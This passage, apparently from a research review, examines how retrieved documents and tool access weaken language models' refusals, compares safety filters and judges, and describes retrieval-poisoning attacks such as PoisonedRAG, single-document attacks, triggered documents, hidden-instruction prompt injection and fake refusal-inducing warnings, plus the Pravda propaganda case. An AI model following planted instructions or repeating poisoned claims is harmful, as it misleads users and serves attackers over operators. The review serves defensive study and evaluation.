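The off-topic pages were about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux. Some gave explicit instructions, but on average they did not make responses to unrelated harmful requests more harmful. The models had the same instructions to fetch and use a page, so neither added length nor an instruction to use a source is enough by itself to increase harm.

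On-topic pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings, raised harm by 0.45 points on average. The increase was statistically reliable for five of the eight models, including three of the four Qwen models, but not for Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the controlled test, where on-topic documents made Qwen more harmful but not Gemma or Llama. Half of the models Nawal and colleagues averaged are versions of Qwen, which may largely explain why their headline result looks worse. A quarter of their requests asked for copyrighted text, so the averages measure more than dangerous help.

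In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a retrieved page. After retrieving a fire warden's guide to responding to bomb threats, it wrote a full threat and added a warning that bomb threats are illegal. The guide covered evacuation and how to record a threat, but not how to write one.

Nawal and colleagues investigated where the harmful content came from in two Qwen models. They disabled each model's tendency to refuse and had it answer the same requests without a page. In 79–91% of cases, the original harmful response shared more vocabulary with this answer than with the opposing page. This suggests that the content came from the model's training, but the comparison covers only 14 cases for one model and 11 for the other.

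They also rewrote the opposing pages to remove words about the harmful subject while keeping the warnings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability that a response would begin with a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The subject of the page seems to matter more than whether it opposes the harm. However, the sample is unclear because the paper reports 50 requests per model for which the page had raised harm, but counts only 26 and 28 such requests in the pool they came from.

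Instructions and tools still seem to add to the effect of relevant text. When Nawal and colleagues had the model fetch the page after seeing the harmful request, the average harm score was 2.66. It was 2.47 when they pasted the page into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before seeing the request. They suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has started acting on it.

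Two studies suggest that giving models tools can weaken their refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears once a model has access to a tool, before anyone instructs it to act. The models still represented the request as harmful internally but refused it less consistently. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal weakened in four of five models when they had tools. This weakening explained only part of the gap between what the models refused in conversation and what they did with tools.

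Retrieving records of its own past tasks can also make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless records led an agent to carry out a request it had previously handled safely. The study suggests that the records' focus on steps to take can override safety rules.

Of the proposed causes, the supplied information has the strongest evidence, since it made every model's answers more harmful in the controlled test. A relevant topic alone can make some models' answers more harmful, apparently because it prompts them to use what they learned in training.

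### When the model chooses whether to search

An agent can also refuse before it retrieves anything. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave models a web address with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21–44% of the harmful requests and 93–99% of the harmless ones.

A model that declines to fetch a page may still answer from its training, so the overall rate of harmful answers has two parts:

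P(harm) = P(fetch) × P(harm | fetch) + P(no fetch) × P(harm | no fetch)

Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for 70.3% of harmful requests and gave a harmful answer in 60.1% of those cases. It never answered harmfully without fetching the page, so its overall rate was 42.2%. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests. It gave a harmful answer every time it fetched the page and 64.5% of the time when it didn't, so its overall rate was 67.2%. A test that counted only harmful answers given after retrieval would put Mistral at 7.8% and Llama at 42.2%, making Mistral look much safer.

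A model is probably more likely to fetch a page for a request it would have answered anyway, so these figures don't show how much harm the fetching caused. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the fetching rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the harmful topic.

Training can reduce harmful output from search agents, at least in small models. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters that were trained with rewards for safe search queries and penalties for unsafe ones. They produced over 90% less harmful output than an agent trained only to be useful, and they answered ordinary questions about as well.

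### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

All these rates depend on automatic judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared the three they used. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's agreement with each of them was lower, at 0.47 and 0.48. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

| Kind of harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
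|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All kinds | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The overall rates look similar, but the judges often flagged different responses. The figures imply that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma agreed on about 86% of responses, mostly because neither flagged them. They agreed on fewer than four in ten of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

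ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual material, which may be why it missed nearly all the answers that helped with fraud. An operator who relied on it alone could conclude that a system was safe against scams when it had barely been tested for them.

The judges also passed some answers that gave the requested information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that some accurate answers passed because they described historical events, and others because the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only. This is why the judged rates were lower than the accuracy rates. However, all the judges showed broadly the same trends across the four conditions, so their disagreement makes the size of the rates more uncertain than the order of the conditions.

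An and colleagues used a single judge to assess the answers, so their exact percentages need similar caution. Their definition of harm may also not suit every system. They note that a tool built on legal statutes might reasonably answer questions that they class as the unauthorised practice of law.

Refusal counts are also hard to interpret, because many refusals with random documents reflected missing information. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 declined without documents, saying the subject was harmful. With random documents, it replied that the documents covered only gardening and plants. The low harm with random documents therefore doesn't show that the models had become more cautious.

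### Larger and newer models

The effect appears in large models as well as small ones. In An and colleagues' study, Llama-3-70B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.8% without documents to 6.9% with safe documents. Yu and colleagues tested versions of Gemma with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The larger versions were generally safer, but all became less safe when used as agents.

Commercial models mostly changed less. Nawal and colleagues tested six of them with pages that opposed the request, excluding the copyright requests. Harm rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which refused most requests to begin with. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

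None of these comparisons includes a leading model of late 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but Llama-3-8B also refused nearly every harmful question until it was given documents, so measuring the effect of retrieval requires testing the same requests with and without it.

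According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 still tended to answer from memory when a search tool declined to return results. The questions were unanswerable rather than harmful, so the result does not show that these models would reveal dangerous information. But operators can't assume a model will withhold an answer just because its search tool returned nothing.

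## Does filtering or demoting unsafe documents before generation reduce harm?

Removing unsafe documents should help most when the index often contains answers to harmful questions. If it rarely does, even a perfect filter would prevent only a small share of harmful answers. In the most direct test so far, a document filter barely changed how often an agent gave harmful answers. Training the agent to search and answer safely reduced harmful answers far more, but it also made the agent refuse more harmless requests.

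### How a filter and a re-ranker treat a harmful passage

Both methods start with a safety classifier that reads each passage d and estimates the probability h(d) that it is harmful. A filter removes the passage if h(d) reaches a threshold t. A safety re-ranker keeps the passage but subtracts a penalty from its relevance score r(d):

s(d) = r(d) − λ·h(d)

The constant λ sets how much relevance the system will give up to avoid harm. The model then receives the passages with the highest s(d).

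Suppose someone asks the health website which medicines are dangerous together. The scores in this example are invented, and t and λ are both 0.5.

| Passage | Relevance r | Harm h | Filter | Re-ranker's score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on poisoning someone unnoticed | 0.90 | 0.95 | Removed | 0.43 |
| Supplement seller's false reassurance | 0.88 | 0.02 | Kept | 0.87 |
| Regulator's leaflet | 0.82 | 0.40 | Kept | 0.62 |
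| Hospital page on blood pressure | 0.75 | 0.10 | Kept | 0.70 |

If the model reads three passages, both methods exclude the forum post. But the re-ranker also moves the hospital page ahead of the leaflet, which has a higher harm score because it describes dangerous combinations. A stricter filter, with t = 0.3, would remove the leaflet. Either way, the seller's false page moves to the top because it contains nothing that looks dangerous.

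A penalty changes only the order of the passages, so the forum post would still reach the model if the search found only three passages. A filter can leave the model with fewer passages, which may itself help slightly. An and colleagues found that models tended to give more unsafe answers as the number of documents grew, although even one document could change a model's behaviour.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that demotes malicious sources. A model rates each source from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, authority and timeliness, and the system averages the ratings. If the model judges a source malicious, the system gives it the minimum score instead and labels it malicious. The source still goes to the component that writes the report, so the protection depends on how that component uses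 the score and the label.

### The most a perfect filter could achieve

An and colleagues did not test a filter, but their results show roughly how much one could have helped. Let p be the share of questions for which the retriever returned an unsafe set of documents, s the rate of unsafe answers with safe sets, and u the rate with unsafe sets. The overall rate is

P(unsafe answer) = (1 − p)·s + p·u

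Suppose a perfect filter made every unsafe set behave like a safe one. The rate would fall to s, a reduction of p(u − s). For Llama-3-8B, p is 5.3%, s is 7.9% and u is 31.5%, so the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The filter would lower this to 7.9%, a cut of about one seventh. Without documents, the same model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions, so most of the increase caused by retrieval would remain. The table gives the same calculation for three more of the eleven models.

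| Model | Unsafe answers, no filter (%) | Unsafe answers, perfect filter (%) | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.2 | 7.9 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 11.4 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.7 | 32% |

The relative reduction in unsafe answers is largest for Claude because it rarely gave them with safe documents, so the unsafe document sets accounted for a larger share of them. For GPT-4o, about eight in nine unsafe answers would remain.

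The true reduction could be larger, because a perfect filter would also remove harmful passages that An and colleagues missed when labelling. It could be smaller if models answer malware questions more readily than other questions regardless of what they retrieve, since most unsafe sets come from malware questions.

### Why another benchmark points to much larger gains

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a much larger effect in RAG-Safety-Bench. Removing the document that contained the answer, and leaving only other documents on the topic, cut Ministral's rate of accurate answers to harmful questions from 90.7% to 18.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 41.3% to 4.3%.

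The two results are compatible because p differed greatly between the tests. In RAG-Safety-Bench, every question came with a document that answered it, while in An and colleagues' test, the search returned an unsafe set of documents for about one question in nineteen. The next table applies each value of p to both sets of results. Only the 9.2% and 41.3% figures are for mixes of documents that the researchers tested.

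| Model and measure | Harmful documents for 5.3% of questions | Harmful documents for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers (An and colleagues) | 9.2% → 7.9%, a cut of 14% | 31.5% → 7.9%, a cut of 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accurate harmful answers (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) | 6.3% → 4.3%, a cut of 31% | 41.3% → 4.3%, a cut of 90% |

Most of the gap between the two studies disappears when p is the same in both. Differences in the documents probably explain the rest, since an article that contains the exact answer helps a model more than a set containing one passage that a classifier flagged. The studies also measured different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

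An operator can estimate how often a retriever returns harmful documents by running a set of harmful questions through it. The share of harmful documents in the index doesn't predict this rate well, because a good retriever will find the few that match. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, added 520 harmful passages to an index of Wikipedia and sent six retrievers the corresponding harmful requests. Five of the six returned a harmful passage as the top result more than 90% of the time.

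BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the retrievers that were best at finding passages for ordinary questions also tended to be best at finding them for harmful ones. Two of the retrievers used language models that had received safety training, but this training made little difference to what they retrieved. When Llama-3-8B was given ten of the retrieved passages, a classifier flagged 67% of its responses as harmful. A language model had written each passage to answer one of the requests, which probably made the passages easier to find than real web pages would be. Even so, a few hundred harmful documents among millions can be almost certain to turn up for the questions they answer. Filtering could help most in such an index, though the study did not test it.

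### What happened when researchers tried filters

Few studies have tried a filter and then measured harm in the final answers. The clearest test is in *SafeSearch*, a 2026 conference paper. *SafeSearch* tested two simple safeguards on a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained only to answer questions correctly. One safeguard removed unsafe documents from the search results, and the other blocked searches with unsafe queries. The researchers also trained a separate version of the agent for safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests. The prompts in one set, WildTeaming, use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals.

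| Version of the agent | Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Unsafe documents removed | 31.7 | 35.2 | 85.7 |
| Unsafe searches blocked | 30.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 |
| Trained for safety | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The document filter lowered the rates by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, about as much as they varied between repeated runs. The rates also fell slightly on all three sets for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter agent. The filter therefore probably had a tiny effect.

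This reduction is smaller than the one-seventh cut calculated for Llama-3-8B, probably for two reasons. The agent did not search for between 27% and 38% of the requests, so the filter could not affect those answers. The index was also a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably gave the filter little to remove. The researchers note that harmful content is more common on the open web, so the test is weak evidence about filters there.

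*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested subtler attacks. It built a benchmark from 100 questions about Chinese news and planted misleading text among the passages that answered them. One kind of planted text was a "soft ad", a product promotion worked into a genuine news passage. Another was a fake safety warning saying that the other passages were distorted and that the best response was to refuse.

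Liang and colleagues tried a filter based on natural language inference, a technique for testing whether one text supports another. It did about as well as no filter against the ads and the fake warnings. A second component, which compressed the passages into a shorter text, removed much of the planted material. But it discarded details needed to answer the questions and made the system less secure when passages contradicted each other.

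The soft ads that Liang and colleagues call a form of "toxicity" are very different from instructions for a weapon, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether filters reduce dangerous help. The fake warning is more relevant to operators of safety filters because it imitates the cautious language that a harm classifier is likely to accept.

A page that contains nothing overtly dangerous can also harm a user who asks a harmless question. Another paper named *SafeSearch*, by Dong, Guo and colleagues, tested this by adding one unreliable website to the search results for 300 harmless questions. Misinformation that was hard to verify posed the greatest threat, and a harm classifier would probably let most of it through.

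Evidence on demotion is even thinner. Huang and colleagues combined demotion of unsafe documents with checks on the user's request, the research plan and the finished report. They report that the whole system raised the rate of successful defences by 16.53% across five models and refused 6% of harmless requests. These figures do not show how much demotion contributed. The 828 test questions also include badly formatted and oversized requests, so a successful defence did not always prevent harm.

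### Classifiers built for conversations

Document filters often use classifiers built for other tasks. An and colleagues point out that Llama Guard was trained mainly on chat responses and is less accurate on documents. Requiring a second model to agree that a document is unsafe, as they did, reduces false alarms but lets more harmful passages through.

A passage may also be harmful only when paired with a particular question, and a classifier that reads the passage alone cannot detect this. An and colleagues found that an encyclopedia's introduction to famous historical malware could help answer a request for instructions for creating malware.

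Showing a safety classifier more text can create new errors. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages should not have changed the verdicts, but they did for 10.9% of the questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions, nearly always from harmful to safe.

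The classifiers had the same problem when they checked answers. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of their verdicts, and of the 150 changes that She and colleagues labelled by hand, 64% were for the worse. One passage did nearly as much damage as ten. Letting the classifiers reason for longer, or telling them how to treat the extra text, helped only slightly.

Operators can avoid much of this by checking the question before the system attaches any documents and, after the model answers, showing the classifier only the question and the answer. They still need a way to judge the documents themselves.

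### Checking the question, checking the answer or training the model

A filter on the user's question can stop a harmful request before any search, so it also prevents harmful answers the model would have given from memory. But people with different intentions can ask the same question. For example, a worried patient and a poisoner might both ask which painkiller is dangerous with a blood-pressure tablet.

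A filter on the finished answer also covers unsafe content from both the retrieved documents and the model's memory, and it can judge what the model wrote. In An and colleagues' data, 9.2% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unsafe. The filter would need to catch only 14% of those to match a perfect document filter, and catching half would reduce the rate to 4.6%.

Testing such a filter requires a different judge from the one the filter uses. If an operator filtered answers with Llama Guard 2, which An and colleagues also used as their judge, the measured rate of harmful answers would fall to zero by definition, even if the filter missed many.

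The choice of classifier matters too. *SafeSearch* compared three automatic judges with human labels on 192 responses to harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 matched the human safety label for 78.1% of responses, gpt-oss-20B for 89.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 94.3%.

Safety instructions are the easiest alternative to add, but their effects vary. Yu and colleagues told agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On one set of harmful requests, LLaMA-3.2-3B refused 98% without retrieval and 86% as a Wikipedia agent, and the instructions raised the agent's refusal rate to 97%. Retrieval had also lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate, to 85%, but the instructions lowered it further to 76%, though its answers scored slightly higher for safety.

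Training changes the agent's behaviour directly. *SafeSearch* trained an agent on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests. When responding to a harmful request, the agent lost 1.5 points for an unsafe answer and earned 1 to 4 points for a safe one, depending on how helpful the answer was. A safe answer might explain the law or suggest a legal alternative.

Without the separate rewards and penalties for search queries, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the harmful requests in the first set, compared with 2.2% with them. The agent trained with them ran searches for 21.8% of the requests in that set, while the agent trained only for correct answers did so for 72.8%.

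The reduction of more than 90% applies only to this larger agent and may be somewhat overstated. The model that judged the answers, gpt-oss-20B, also supplied the rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers instead, the harmful rates on the three sets were 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7%, still 79–85% lower than without safety training. Safety training worked less well on the smaller agent. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, its harmful rate fell by about three quarters on two sets but by less than half on WildTeaming, from 88.6% to 48.9%.

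Nobody has shown that the same training works as well on the much larger models behind commercial products. Operators who rent such a model often can't retrain it, so they would have to filter the questions and answers instead.

### What over-blocking costs

A document filter affects every user, although only a few ask harmful questions. Suppose one in 1,000 questions to a website is harmful, and its model behaves like Llama-3-8B in An and colleagues' test. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 would be harmful, and a perfect filter would prevent about one unsafe answer. If a real filter also removed a needed passage for an illustrative 1% of the harmless questions, it would damage about 1,000 good answers. One set of working instructions for a weapon could still do more harm than 1,000 incomplete answers about history, so the right balance depends on what the index contains.

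Filtering would lose useful information mainly on subjects where it overlaps with dangerous information. A filter strict enough to remove the answers in RAG-Safety-Bench would have to remove Wikipedia material about explosives, chemical weapons, drugs and suicide that historians, doctors and people worried about a friend may need. In security, a description of how an attack works often also explains how to stop it.

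In medicine, removing a document can make an answer more dangerous. If the filter drops the regulator's leaflet because it describes a harmful combination, the seller's page may be the only one left that addresses the patient's question, and the patient would then receive its false reassurance.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal these losses. In *SafeSearch*, the agent answered 55.1% of trivia questions correctly with the document filter and 54.9% without it, but answering trivia rarely requires a passage that looks dangerous. An operator would learn more by testing the filter with harmless questions about poisons, weapons and security flaws.

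The researchers gave the agents such a test, using 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but they did not include the document filter. The agent trained only for correct answers refused 1.0% of the requests, the safety-trained agent refused 12.1%, and a version trained without the reward for helpfulness refused 27.3%. Some of these refusals were mild. For example, when asked for harmless compounds that would imitate a dangerous reaction in a video, the agent declined but offered safe alternatives.

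Systems can also limit the damage from filtering by removing less. Huang and colleagues' agent blocks a request or report only at the highest of three severity levels and edits the text at the lower two. When its confidence is low, it refers the decision to a person. How much to remove depends on the users. As Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out, information suitable for a trained intelligence officer may not be suitable for a schoolchild.

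## How can an index be poisoned, and does it happen in practice?

A document planted to change an answer doesn't need to contain the dangerous text that a safety filter looks for. In laboratory tests, planting five documents per question among millions of passages made models give the attacker's answer to about nine in ten targeted questions. Later attacks needed only one document. On the open web, chatbots sometimes repeat and cite Russian propaganda, mostly on subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Researchers disagree about whether a deliberate effort to influence AI is responsible.

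### Getting retrieved and being believed

Someone who wants the health website to approve the dangerous combination of medicines needs a page that the retriever will select and that will lead the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A document meets the first if it is among the k passages most similar to the target question. The researchers checked the second by giving a model the document alone, reasoning that a text that produces the attacker's answer by itself will probably also influence the model alongside other passages.

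The two conditions can conflict. A page that closely echoed the patient's question but gave no advice would rank high without changing the answer. A persuasive article on how safe the painkiller is might never be retrieved for a question about two medicines. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted document two parts, one for each condition.

They measured the result with the attack success rate (ASR):

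ASR = (1/M) · Σ 1[yᵢ = Rᵢ],  i = 1, …, M

M is the number of target questions, Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for question i, and yᵢ is the answer the system gives after the attacker has added documents. The bracket equals 1 if yᵢ matches Rᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. A refusal, or a wrong answer that the attacker didn't choose, counts as a failed attack, so a low rate doesn't show that the answers stayed correct.

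Software counted an attack as successful if the attacker's false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. This seems to have mattered little. When the researchers graded responses from five models by hand, the success rates were within eight percentage points of the automatic ones.

### Five documents among millions

Zou and colleagues used two collections from Wikipedia, with 2.7 and 5.2 million passages, and a third with 8.8 million passages from web documents. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions with short answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five documents per question, and the retriever then gave the model the five top-ranked passages.

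The simulated attacker could not read the index or send queries to the retriever or the model. Even so, the attack success rate was between 88% and 99% across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of Llama 2. An attacker who knew the retriever's internal workings did about as well. The attack also took little effort, since GPT-4 needed only one to three attempts on average to write the false part of each document.

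Comparisons with simpler attacks show why both conditions matter. The table gives PaLM 2's results, as percentages, on one Wikipedia collection (Natural Questions) and the web collection (MS-MARCO).

| Planted text | Wikipedia: planted share of retrieved passages | Wikipedia: attack success | Web: planted share of retrieved passages | Web: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to retrieve, no false claim | 100 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
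| False claim, nothing added to aid retrieval | 48 | 69 | 36 | 57 |
| Both | 96 | 97 | 89 | 91 |

On the other Wikipedia collection, HotpotQA, the false claims filled 99% of the retrieved places without any help and succeeded on every question. A person who publishes a false article on an obscure subject can therefore meet both conditions without knowing anything about retrieval.

Larger and more complex systems were also vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 94–100% of questions with an index of 21 million passages, built from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia like the one that Lewis and colleagues used. Two RAG methods that assess retrieved passages before relying on them lowered the rate to 73–87%. Agents that could search several times gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets. The lower rates may be partly because agents write their own search queries.

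The attack also works on other models. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) added the same planted documents to the full Natural Questions collection, but used a different retriever and a panel of Claude, Mistral and Llama models. Without defences, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 97% originally. They attribute the difference to the retriever and the models.

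### What the experiments give the attacker

The attacker's biggest advantage in these tests was the lack of competing evidence. The attacker planted five documents and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received almost nothing else. The main result is therefore better evidence of how easily planted text fills the search results than of how models weigh conflicting sources.

A test with more passages partly addresses this objection. Mohanty and colleagues report that the original attack still succeeded 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50 passages, of which at most one in ten was planted. The competing evidence therefore greatly reduced the attack's success but fell far short of stopping it.

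The attacker also knew which questions to target. The exact wording mattered less, because the attack still succeeded on 79–93% of questions after GPT-4 rephrased them. But an attacker has to guess what people will ask, and changing the answers to 1,000 questions this way would take 5,000 documents.

It is harder to judge whether an attacker could add documents to an index. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but they added their own documents to a downloaded copy, where volunteer editors had no chance to remove them. A company archive may accept documents only from insiders. Anyone can publish on the open web, but the page must then rank well in a commercial search engine, where ranking depends on more than how closely the text matches the question.

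The questions also made the attack easier, because they were trivia with short answers. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered only 70–83% of them correctly, so it may not have learned some of the facts well enough to reject a false passage. Attacks could be harder on well-known facts or on questions that call for long, balanced answers. The tests also used language models from 2024 or earlier.

### Attacks with a single document

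Critics of this design argued that planting enough documents to outnumber the genuine ones takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. CorruptRAG, a later attack, plants only one document per question. Mohanty and colleagues report that its two versions succeeded 86–98% of the time on the same three sets of questions.

*PoisonedRAG* could succeed by crowding out the genuine passages, but a single planted document usually has to override them. CorruptRAG's results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can repeat a false claim from one passage even when several others contradict it. How that passage is written probably matters a lot. Mohanty and colleagues' own attack succeeded only 13% of the time when one passage in five was planted, although it had to get past their defences, and they did not test CorruptRAG's documents.

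*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes another single-document attack, AuthChain, and tests it on six models. The attack also works on questions that require several linked facts. Tran and colleagues explain that AuthChain's documents contain a complete chain of evidence and signs of authority. A model that reads only the text cannot tell whether those signs are genuine, because anyone can write that a regulator has approved a claim.

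### Other kinds of poison

A planted document can do more than state a false fact. Tran and colleagues also describe documents that work only when a question contains certain words, called triggers, and documents that contain instructions for the model. Other planted documents are meant to stop the system from answering, like the fake safety warnings that Liang and colleagues tested. The table gives an invented example of each kind for the health website.

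| Kind of document | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A page states that the two medicines are safe together | The patient gets wrong advice |
| Triggered document | A misleading page that the retriever returns only for questions naming one brand | Tests that leave out the brand name look normal |
| Hidden instruction | A page contains text telling the model to recommend a particular supplement | The model follows the page's author instead of the operator |
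| Refusal document | A page warns that all the other sources are unreliable | The patient gets no answer |

Hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, an attack that puts commands in text a model is supposed to treat as information. In Zou and colleagues' tests on PaLM 2, hidden instructions succeeded 62–93% of the time, compared with 91–99% for false statements, partly because the retriever found fewer of them. Commands are also easier to detect, since ordinary articles rarely address a language model. But a command could make an agent send a message or reveal a private file, while a false statement can only mislead the reader.

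Triggered documents are harder to notice because the system behaves normally when the trigger is absent, but they also require more of the attacker. Tran and colleagues describe two such attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison, that assume the attacker fully knows both the retriever and the language model. Another, TrojanRAG, tampers with the retriever during training, so replacing the poisoned documents would not repair it.

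UniC-RAG, an attack that Tran and colleagues also describe, uses a small shared set of documents to influence answers to a wide range of questions, so the attacker does not need to write separate documents for each one. Its success depends on how closely the questions used to prepare the attack resemble those that people ask.

### A propaganda network in the search results

The best-known case from the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and linked it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one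 of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, so the nonprofit suspected that the articles were meant for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested whether the network's claims reached chatbots. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false claims that the network had spread and wrote three prompts for each. One asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Ten chatbots each answered all 45 prompts. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% gave no real answer.

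Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories, and seven of the ten chatbots cited at least one. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, six chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned it, and the platform had never been available in Ukraine.

The headline rate overstates the risk to ordinary users. One third of the prompts were attempts to produce misinformation, some with instructions meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for these prompts. It also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caution. Still, the question about Truth Social was straightforward. When simply asked whether soldiers from Ukraine's Azov unit had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots also wrongly said yes.

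The chatbots cited only 92 different Pravda articles, so NewsGuard goes well beyond its data when it states that the network's 3.6 million articles are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim did not link to the network. Some of those came from chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have used different websites or information from training. The links are evidence that chatbots retrieved Pravda pages during a search, but not that the network changed what any model learned in training.

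### Manipulation or missing coverage

The study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) offers data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic with little reliable information, so a search returns whatever exists. If only the supplement seller has written about a combination of medicines, the seller's page will come first without any manipulation.

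On April 22, 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched very specific claims in Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones. Four of them used the links to support a false claim. Most noted that the claims were unverified or disputed, but about a third of those that did not endorse the claim presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

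The averages hide large differences between chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so it may have linked to the network in as many as a third of its 104 answers. Gemini also gave different verdicts on the same prompt 17% of the time. NewsGuard asked each question only once, and repeating such an audit on another day could easily give a different result for a chatbot this inconsistent.

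Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards. These objections are fair, and the difference in prompts probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later study left out. Timing may also have contributed, because the second test took place weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then the companies had had time to respond, and a search on one of NewsGuard's claims could find an article debunking it.

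The 416 answers are repeated responses to only 13 prompts, so they can't give a reliable rate for Russian propaganda in general. The researchers call their study preliminary.

They attribute the links to data voids mainly because the links appeared in response to prompts on obscure subjects. They argue that successful grooming would have caused chatbots to cite Pravda on many subjects. This is reasonable if grooming means changing a model through its training data, but it is a much weaker argument against poisoning through search. The documents in *PoisonedRAG* also affect only the questions they match, and they work best where there is little competing evidence, so someone poisoning search results on purpose would produce the same pattern.

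The two explanations are compatible, since a planted page is most likely to be retrieved in a data void. It is unclear whether the network's operators aim for such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues think they don't, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject, but they acknowledge that another campaign could target gaps deliberately. The publisher's intention makes no difference to a user who receives a false answer, but it affects the remedy. More reporting on neglected subjects would help in either case, while blocking the network's sites would have prevented at most four of the 21 answers that supported false claims.

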